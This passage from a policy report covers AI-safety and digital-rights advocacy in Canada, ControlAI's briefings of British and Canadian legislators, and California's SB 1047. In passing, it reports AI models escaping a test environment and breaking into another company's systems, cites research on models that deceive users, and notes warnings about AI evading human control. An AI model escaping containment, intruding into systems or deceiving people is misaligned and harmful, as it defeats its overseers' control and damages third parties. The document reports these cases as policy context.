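Civil-society organisations responded to the sprint with an open letter to Solomon in October 2025. They asked for a later deadline and a more representative Task Force, and complained that the questionnaire favoured particular outcomes. Fung made a similar complaint for OpenMedia, a rights group that campaigns on internet policy, writing in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the sprint had included almost no questions about harms and risks. Her count of "over 160" signatories includes academics and other individuals, though accounts of the letter often mention 160 organisations. By the end of March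 2026 the letter had 275 signatories.

Many of the signatories boycotted the sprint and announced a People's Consultation on AI, which opened in January 2026. The organisers included the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (Carolino, 2026, *People’s Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation*). In a launch statement published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2026), they invited submissions ranging from the results of neighbourhood discussions to expert analyses. They provided background material and a guide to holding a "micro-consultation" at work, at school or among friends. They promised to publish every submission and send it to the government, and later extended the deadline from 15 March to 23 March.

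The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, including 12 from micro-consultations. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) gives examples. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted human-rights assessments of AI in the public sector and more openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. One micro-consultation suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. Several submissions raised the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police.

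Cynthia Khoo of the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, sent the package on 30 March to Prime Minister Mark Carney, Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly. She copied in other ministers and the clerks of five parliamentary committees. Marita (2026), in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*, forwarded Khoo's email to a group that had held one of the micro-consultations. In the email, Khoo said that the views in the package had been missing from the October sprint, partly because groups lacked the capacity to respond in time and partly because they were protesting.

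The boycott meant that the October summary was written without the boycotters' input. It also let officials compare 65 submissions with the sprint's more than 11,300 and conclude that the sprint had been more popular. The numbers aren't really comparable, because a coalition or a neighbourhood meeting counted as one submission. OpenMedia signed the open letter but also sent ministers its own recommendations on 5 November, so it objected to the process while still taking part in it.

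Solomon told MPs in February that the strategy would appear by the end of March, but it slipped to June, which gave officials two months to read the submissions. His foreword to the strategy credits the 11,000 submissions and the Task Force but does not mention the People's Consultation.

### What the groups wanted

In August 2025 OpenMedia surveyed its community, which it counts at more than 240,000 people, and received 3,020 responses. Fung presents these as the views of "Canadians", although people who follow a digital-rights campaign are unlikely to be typical. OpenMedia asked for precautionary rules that apply before companies release new models, with stricter oversight of riskier uses, as in the EU. It also wanted labels on AI-generated content, payment for creators, limits on the energy and water used by data centres, retraining for workers and a new, broader consultation.

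The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) is a coalition of 45 organisations, including unions, faith groups and refugee advocates, that formed after Canada passed its Anti-Terrorism Act in 2001. Its submission, *People’s Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on the coalition's work on surveillance. The nine recommendations, which ICLMG (2026) also published separately, included an independent regulator and a law covering police, intelligence agencies and the military as well as companies. The coalition opposed any exemption for national security and wanted Parliament to ban uses such as social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, and letting AI decide on immigration status or control autonomous weapons.

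AI safety groups agreed with more of this than one would expect from the supposed contest between "safety" and "fairness". AIGS also wanted labels on AI output and nationwide consultations. It had tried for years to keep AI regulation away from ISED, the industry ministry, and ICLMG wanted neither that ministry nor the AI minister to lead future consultations. ICLMG also cited research on models that deceive their users, one of the main worries of AI safety groups, and doubted that safety training removes the behaviour.

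ICLMG proposed banning certain uses of AI, so the same face-recognition software could be legal in a phone and illegal in a police camera. AIGS proposed banning certain capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, regardless of who owned the system or how they used it. One law could include both kinds of ban, but a government with limited time might write only one. The bans on uses would be easier to enforce, because Canadian police forces and employers are within reach of Canadian law and most developers of frontier AI are not.

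That problem is also why AI safety advocates looked abroad. In June 2026, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio oversees. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, they favoured having "middle powers" form an authority over AI companies that would be independent of the United States and China. One adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development on his own, "nothing would happen". Rights groups, by contrast, directed most of their demands at the federal government.

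### What *AI for All* contained

The table compares these demands with the government's commitments in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

| Demand | Who wanted it | Commitment in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules before release | OpenMedia; AIGS in 2023 | None, but a certification programme for trustworthy products |
| An independent AI regulator | ICLMG; AIGS in 2023 | None, but C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute to track risks, do research and evaluate models |
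| A list of bans | ICLMG (uses); AIGS (capabilities) | None, but legal tools against deepfakes |
| Labels on AI output | OpenMedia; AIGS | "Work on" transparency, including watermarks |
| Stronger privacy protection | OpenMedia; ICLMG | A law that recognises a fundamental right to privacy |
| A global agreement on advanced AI | AIGS | Shared standards and a technology alliance with friendly countries |

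Rights groups did better than AI safety groups, mainly because the government chose to legislate on privacy and online safety. The online-safety laws were to cover children, deepfakes and interactions with chatbots. But the People's Consultation can hardly have caused either commitment. By 2 February, eight weeks before Khoo sent the package, Solomon had told MPs that the government was finalising a privacy bill. The privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had also been calling for a stronger law, and the failed Bill C-27 had contained one. Rights groups may have helped to keep attention on privacy law over those years, but officials and the commissioner already wanted what they were asking for.

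The strategy gave much more money to business than to the AI Safety Institute. It set aside C$700 million for computing power for small and medium-sized firms and C$500 million for a fund to invest in growing AI companies. It allocated C$50 million to the institute, the same amount as for a programme to help artists use AI and a tenth of what AIGS had requested in 2023 for safety and governance research.

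The government acknowledged in the strategy that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. AIGS would treat this as a reason to restrain the technology, but the government treated low trust and poor understanding as obstacles to adoption, and aimed to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. On this view, safety laws are worth having because people who feel protected will use AI more.

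Four days later, the Canadian Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, welcomed the commitments on privacy and equity. But the commission's *Artificial intelligence should benefit everyone* (2026) also called for strong oversight and for human-rights assessments before anyone uses AI in areas such as hiring, housing and policing. Rights groups had made similar demands without success.

In July the government opened a consultation on AI transparency, covering deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency*, 2026). Many people had asked for action on this, including OpenMedia, AIGS, a Commons committee and Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who urged MPs to pass an AI Transparency Act.

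### The parliamentary studies

At least four parliamentary committees examined AI policy while the government was preparing its strategy or soon after. The Commons heritage committee, which had heard from AIGS in October 2025, reported first. In April 2026 it made 13 recommendations, which included putting standard, visible labels on AI content and requiring developers to get permission before training models on copyrighted works (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*).

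The permission rule is the clearest case of a recommendation that reflected the witnesses' views. Geist (2026), in *AI Without Canada*, counted 43 witnesses over seven meetings, most of them from copyright collectives, cultural industry associations and cultural policy groups. Many of these groups are non-profits, but they resemble trade associations more than rights groups because they represent people with money at stake. Geist is not neutral either, as he had argued against such barriers before the committee. He objects that the EU lets developers use works unless the owner opts out, and that Japan is more permissive still. If Canadian works cost more to use, he expects developers to leave them out, just as Meta blocked news in Canada when a law required platforms to pay for links. In its culture plans in *AI for All*, the government offered creators the C$50 million programme but did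 not adopt the rule.

The Commons industry committee had a wider range of witnesses. In March it heard Geist, Bengio and the privacy scholar Colin Bennett together. Geist warned against reviving Bill C-27, which he considered a rushed imitation of the EU's approach, and asked for privacy and transparency laws instead. He acknowledged in *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026) that most of the questions went to Bengio. In April, Jim Balsillie, the former head of BlackBerry, told the committee that he would grade the government's year of work on AI as "did not attend". He mainly complained that Canada was letting foreign firms own its data and technology (Global News, *Canada hasn't yet left the 'locker room' in AI race, experts warn*).

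The committee finished hearing witnesses on 16 June, after the strategy came out, and planned to report in the autumn. Giuliani (2026), a volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, noted that autonomous weapons had come up only once in the study, during Bengio's testimony. He also described Scassa's proposal for a national body to coordinate AI regulation between Ottawa and the provinces.

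The Senate of Canada's human rights committee studied AI from February to May. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it found that without attention to human rights the harms of AI may outweigh its benefits, and it criticised workplace surveillance, discriminatory algorithms and the lack of accountability. These conclusions are close to the position of the People's Consultation, whose organisers had sent the package to the committee's clerk halfway through the study. They may have influenced the committee, though a committee on human rights was likely to raise these subjects anyway. The transport and communications committee studied AI regulation separately, and Geist repeated his case for a transparency law there in April, as he records in Geist (2026), *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*.

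### The autumn of 2026

The government moved closer to the AI safety groups' position in September, after the executives' warnings and after an AI researcher publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Canada and Germany have promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, a system intended to be trustworthy by design.

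LawZero had better access than any advocacy group. Its co-president, Sam Ramadori, sat on the Task Force, and the government had praised it in *AI for All*. The grant also suited the government's economic aims. In the strategy, ministers described safe Canadian models as strategic assets that might succeed commercially, and CityNews quoted Germany's digital minister saying the two countries' alliance was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. A government with no particular fear of superintelligence could have made the same investment. Even if Canada paid the full grant, that and the Safety Institute's money would total C$350 million, still well below AIGS's 2023 figure.

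Carney wanted to model his proposed "technology stability board" on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. He once chaired that board, which probably influenced his idea. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind governments, so a copy of it would be much weaker than the treaty AIGS wanted. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, opposed letting a few American companies set the rules and accused them of seeking regulatory capture. He said he wanted many parties to help set policy, based on the technology as it exists today. He also called numerical estimates of extinction risk misleading.

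The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Canada signed in November, came closer to what AI safety groups wanted from companies. Nichols lists Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the signatories. Ten companies joined them and agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. Cohere signed too, despite Gomez's objections in September. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

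The declaration resembled the middle-power coalition that advocates had discussed in June, but Carney had called for middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos months before that meeting. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Canadian AI pioneer, had also been calling for similar measures.

Carney also replaced the Task Force with the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which launched on 2 October, according to ISED. *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* (Kervin, 2026) describes its members as researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders, again with no mention of civil society groups. Parliament may be more open to such groups. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports that by December, MPs from several parties were interested in creating a permanent Commons committee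 on AI. With such a committee, small groups such as AIGS would have one set of members to get to know, instead of making their case to the ethics, industry and heritage committees in turn.

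## ControlAI: briefing legislators one by one

ControlAI is a British AI safety group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Its staff meet legislators individually, tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to take a public position. They began with British parliamentarians in late 2024 and have since expanded to Canada, the United States and Germany.

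### People, money and the demand for a ban

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. He previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture, directs ControlAI's US work. The group's briefings borrow arguments from *The Compendium*, a long essay on AI risk whose first author is Leahy. These links explain where many of ControlAI's ideas come from, but they are not evidence that Conjecture funds it.

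*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) describes a team of fewer than 15 people working on a small budget. Miotti's published summary does not state the budget or name any donors. Paying that many people must cost many times the C$80,000 that AIGS took in during 2025.

Miotti wants national bans on superintelligence and an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with inspections and sanctions, but he would leave other AI development alone. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of "pacing" AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that a slower pace would give safety research time to catch up. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. He and Amodei disagree about whether anyone could learn to control a superintelligence in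 the time gained.

### From a cold email to a public signature

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, has described the method in two articles. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she says she first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. If they didn't answer, she kept sending polite reminders, and some thanked her for it.

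A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and usually two ControlAI staff attend. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One assistant told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Few offices have anyone with time to study AI, because MPs typically have three to five assistants, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

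She opens with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets the parliamentarian read the names. If she made the claim herself, she would have to prove it on her own authority. She then explains that the signatories are worried because developers train an AI system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so it is "grown, not built", and they understand little of what goes on inside it. She quotes Amodei's guess that they understand perhaps 3%. She also brings press cuttings and a poll that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

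Some parliamentarians suspect that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, and answers that independent scientists give the same warning and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Another parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptable project. García Martínez asked people who held this view whether boards always prevent harm.

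The briefing ends with a request to sign a short text, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. Signatories note the experts' warning about extinction, agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and urge the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The text does not mention a ban, which is ControlAI's main demand, so a parliamentarian can sign it and still oppose one.

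In the meeting, staff also ask for introductions to colleagues. Afterwards they offer help with speeches, amendments and bills. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez (2026) recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation.

ControlAI combines the briefings with publicity. Miotti counts 18 media publications resulting from its work and 14 videos made with online creators. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used a tool on ControlAI's website to send over 160,000 messages to legislators.

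In Britain, the emails seem to have mattered much less than the briefings. lgonza estimates in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that more than 10,000 emails from subscribers directly produced five to ten signatures. That is at best about one signature per thousand emails, compared with roughly one for every two briefings.

### The British numbers

ControlAI has variously dated the start of the campaign to September, November and December 2024. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about one in three had signed. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

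The share who signed after a briefing had risen to 48.5%. This figure excludes politicians who already supported the campaign and those who signed by email or before their meeting started. If all 160 or so meetings were with different, uncommitted politicians, that rate would give about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come without a briefing, perhaps through colleagues or because the subject was becoming better known.

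These are the group's own figures, and the fullest analysis of them comes from its allies. lgonza and a co-author belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft before publication. They disclose this conflict of interest. Outsiders cannot easily check the meetings, because MPs do not have to disclose them and the British lobbying register omits a group's own employees. The signatures are better evidence, since ControlAI publishes the names.

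Politicians who agree to spend 45 minutes on AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the emails, so a rate of 48.5% does not mean that ControlAI could win over half of Parliament.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, had gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months amount to about 94 a year, from some three full-time advisers working on the UK. Zero Hour, however, asked for support for a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's statement asked the government to do something it had already promised. lgonza nevertheless classes both as demanding requests.

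Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is a more useful comparison for judging whether signatures lead to laws. It got signatures from 412 MPs and ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008. It also had around 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, neither of which ControlAI has in Britain.

### Canada

ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who formerly worked with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, leads the work. ControlAI also claims he briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026, more than any other non-profit's whole Canadian operation did that month. The federal lobbying registry could help test these claims.

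In Canada, ControlAI testified before the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications, and the Commons committees on ethics and on industry. It also asks for more in Canada than in Britain. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* describes a statement in which MPs and senators from several parties call for Canada to negotiate a verifiable international prohibition.

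Miotti says ControlAI's work "led to a series of hearings" in Ottawa. It may have contributed, but AIGS was emailing MPs during the same months and appeared at the same ethics committee hearing in January 2026. Bengio, who testified to the industry committee, is prominent enough that his involvement could also explain the hearings. A statement from a committee member that a briefing was the reason for inviting witnesses would settle the question, but Miotti's summary cites none. The government's June 2026 strategy contained no prohibition.

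### What the briefings produced at Westminster

The evidence from Britain is much better, because several parliamentarians acknowledged ControlAI's help. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a Lords debate on whether advanced AI would stay controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban.

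Seven of the first nine speakers are on ControlAI's list of signatories, though some may have signed after the debate. Two of them made points that also appear in García Martínez's briefings. Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith repeated Amodei's 3% remark. Both points were also circulating elsewhere, so the overlap only suggests that the briefings were the source. Not all the signatories argued for a ban. Baroness Kidron spent most of her speech on Britain's dependence on American technology companies.

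Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, thanked ControlAI as he opened a second debate, on an international moratorium. It drew more disagreement than the first. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would obstruct it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to compel companies to let the government's AI Security Institute test their models. Lord Stevenson hoped that ministers had no plan to suppress superintelligence at all. But Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, set out ControlAI's proposals in some detail, including licences for advanced AI and proof of safety before deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). AIGS had asked for a similar licensing system in Canada in 2023.

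In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, another signatory, proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill, drafted with input from ControlAI. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Clement-Jones later proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

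Sobel went further on 8 September, when UK Parliament (2026) listed his motion on artificial superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP outside the government a few minutes to make the case for a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drew up the bill. The group had earlier taken a draft to the prime minister's office and advertised on its website for a parliamentarian to introduce it. The opening of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* and the description of Sobel's bill both refer to prohibiting the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems. Of all the events in the British campaign, this one has the best-documented link to ControlAI.

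The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system capable of seriously damaging British security by displacing, evading or disabling the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A regulator could hardly test for this capability until a developer had built the system, and by then a ban might be too late. In practice, the bill therefore depends on its powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build a superintelligence.

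Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham, in a letter that ControlAI published, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published this call for a ban only a few days after the bill's introduction, whereas it had needed about 16 months to get 93 signatures at Westminster for its milder statement.

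Events outside Parliament probably helped. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported similar incidents, and one of its engineers resigned with a public warning about extinction. These events may explain why so many people signed in September, but the Lords debates and Sobel's amendment came months earlier.

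### Still no frontier AI bill

The government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and ControlAI's signatories asked it to keep that promise. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister, asked about AI legislation in July 2026, pointed to a planned "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill either.

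Ministers also refused to support Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that they were nevertheless "exploring" narrower measures on national security. A private member's bill, one introduced by a legislator who is not a minister, rarely becomes law without government support because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but according to Mondaq the bill was unlikely to get much further.

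On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Lord Alton, who has chaired the committee, and Sobel both signed ControlAI's statement, so some of the people involved knew the group's arguments. But the committee asked for a law to protect human rights from AI generally, which is closer to what rights groups want than to a ban on superintelligence, and it could have made that recommendation without ControlAI.

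Measured by preference attainment, the British campaign had achieved nothing in law by September 2026. But the Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that passing a ban matters less than the shift of AI safety from technology policy to national security, where governments accept higher economic costs. ControlAI has framed superintelligence as a security threat since its first briefings, and the measures ministers were exploring fit that framing. Ministers also had other reasons to adopt it, including a 2025 warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control.

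One obstacle is that ministers decide whether to introduce a government bill, and ControlAI mostly persuades people who do not run the government. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry's meetings outnumbered everyone else's by almost nine to one. The comparison is uneven because ControlAI's campaign is aimed at Parliament, and the group did brief the prime minister's office.

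### Should advocates talk about extinction?

ControlAI bases its strategy on the belief that most politicians have never heard the case for preventing superintelligence. Miotti argues that governments will not accept the burdens of a ban, or stay vigilant for long, unless they understand the danger. A group that proposes only modest measures never tells them about it. García Martínez adds that advocates who soften the message for some audiences lose trust when people learn that others were told something different, and that politicians who have signed can persuade their colleagues.

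Her best evidence is that more than 100 parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement, even though the parliamentary staff and MPs who first saw it said that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". She sometimes believed them. The signatures show that politicians will endorse blunt language in public, but not that such language leads governments to act. The refusal of Sobel's bill is evidence so far that it doesn't.

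In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues for working with governments' existing aims. She points out that political interest can disappear quickly. The "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Advocates cannot always reverse such a change with better arguments, so she recommends that some of them treat the level of interest as fixed and propose measures that reduce AI risk while serving another goal.

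Whittlestone says, for example, that a government seeking innovation could fund protective technology such as AI-assisted vaccine development, which would also help against engineered diseases. A government concerned about security or growth could improve its ability to monitor AI. Any government could prepare for an AI-related emergency, such as a wave of cyber-attacks on infrastructure. She insists that the benefit besides safety must be real, because disguising a safety policy as something else would be dishonest.

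The AI Security Institute is her strongest British example. It survived a change of government, and ministers cite it whenever peers ask about superintelligence. In February 2026, Lord Leong, answering for the government, told Baroness Berger that the institute helped to assess serious risks (Parallel Parliament (2026)). But Tarassenko had pointed out in January that its tests depended on voluntary agreements with companies. A measure that suits a government's existing aims can also give ministers a reason to do nothing more.

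The "kill switch" complicates the argument for both sides. ControlAI's supporters proposed it as a limited emergency power, much like the crisis preparation that Whittlestone recommends. The government rejected it as well, so modest demands do not guarantee success. ControlAI has been more willing to compromise than its rhetoric suggests. It asked British politicians to endorse regulation that Labour had already promised, and focused on prohibition only after many of them had signed.

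Whittlestone wants some advocates to follow the incremental path, but she also wants advocates to try to raise political interest, which is ControlAI's main work, and to prepare policies for when an accident or a new capability makes governments pay attention. ControlAI had already drafted its bill when such a moment came in the summer of 2026.

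## State AI safety laws in the US: from California's SB 1047 to SB 53 and after

Outside groups often bring bills to California legislators, and are known as the bills' sponsors. Non-profit sponsors put forward SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first in a US state aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

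### What a sponsor does

In the US Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is the person or group that brought the author the idea or the wording, as Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*.

Cramer, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates, says they help draft the bills they sponsor, meet legislators, testify, recruit other groups, write fact sheets and sample letters, and deal with the media. When opponents demand changes, the sponsor helps the bill's author decide what to give up. In *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, LeBov and Micheli (2023) warn lobbyists whose clients sponsor a bill that "the bill is truly your responsibility" and that they will work almost as extra staff for the bill's author.

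A bill's author still decides the final text, though other legislators can change it. A bill usually passes through at least four committees and both chambers, which have 120 members in total, according to the California Globe.

In the 2013–14 session, 67% of bills with a listed sponsor became law, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. Some of that difference may come from the sponsors' work, but experienced groups also pick bills that have a good chance of passing. Listing a sponsor is optional, and staff and lobbyists told KQED that legislators often refuse to identify the groups involved.

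### SB 1047 in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three groups as sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the research non-profit behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another was Encode Justice, now called Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, was more concerned with corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, said in a release from Wiener's office that it was time to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power".

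California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that spring. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that AIGS had expected to be out of date before Canada could pass a law. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone to use a weapon of mass destruction or to do $500 million of damage through cyber-attacks on infrastructure. A developer that ruled this out had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and test the trained model. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

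A new Frontier Model Division would review the certificates, and developers would report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Owners of large computing clusters would have to find out which customers were planning to train a model of this size. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also order the developer to shut the model down or delete it.

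By June the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. An Assembly committee then tightened it by removing an exemption from some of the duties and requiring outside audits from 2028. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "not onerous" and said the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

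OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. In August, an industry coalition wrote that the bill would fragment national policy and damage innovation. Its letter, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Some critics also claimed that developers could go to prison for honest mistakes about safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* treats this claim as one of several distortions of the bill's text.

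Wiener made large concessions on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described them for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The new text had no perjury penalty and no Frontier Model Division, though a Board of Frontier Models remained. It limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. It also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model, which mattered to developers who build on open-source systems. Not every change weakened the bill, since companies would now have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to an agency.

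The amendments also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose them. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so judges have long experience applying it. Brookings thought the change would probably mean less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

Calvin attributed the amendments to talks with industry, academics and the open-source community. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* gave most of the credit to Anthropic. If that is right, the company had more effect on the final text than the associations that opposed the whole bill, because it was willing to propose wording. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), some observers thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

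The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour. The Senate then agreed to the Assembly's changes by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. More senators opposed the bill than in May, although it was by then weaker in several respects.

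### The veto and what followed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, regardless of whether they involved critical decisions or sensitive data.

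Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but rejected the argument that California should leave AI safety to the federal government. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation.

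Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose how they manage risk and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also stressed independent evaluation. To explain why disclosure mattered, it cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

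### SB 53 in 2025

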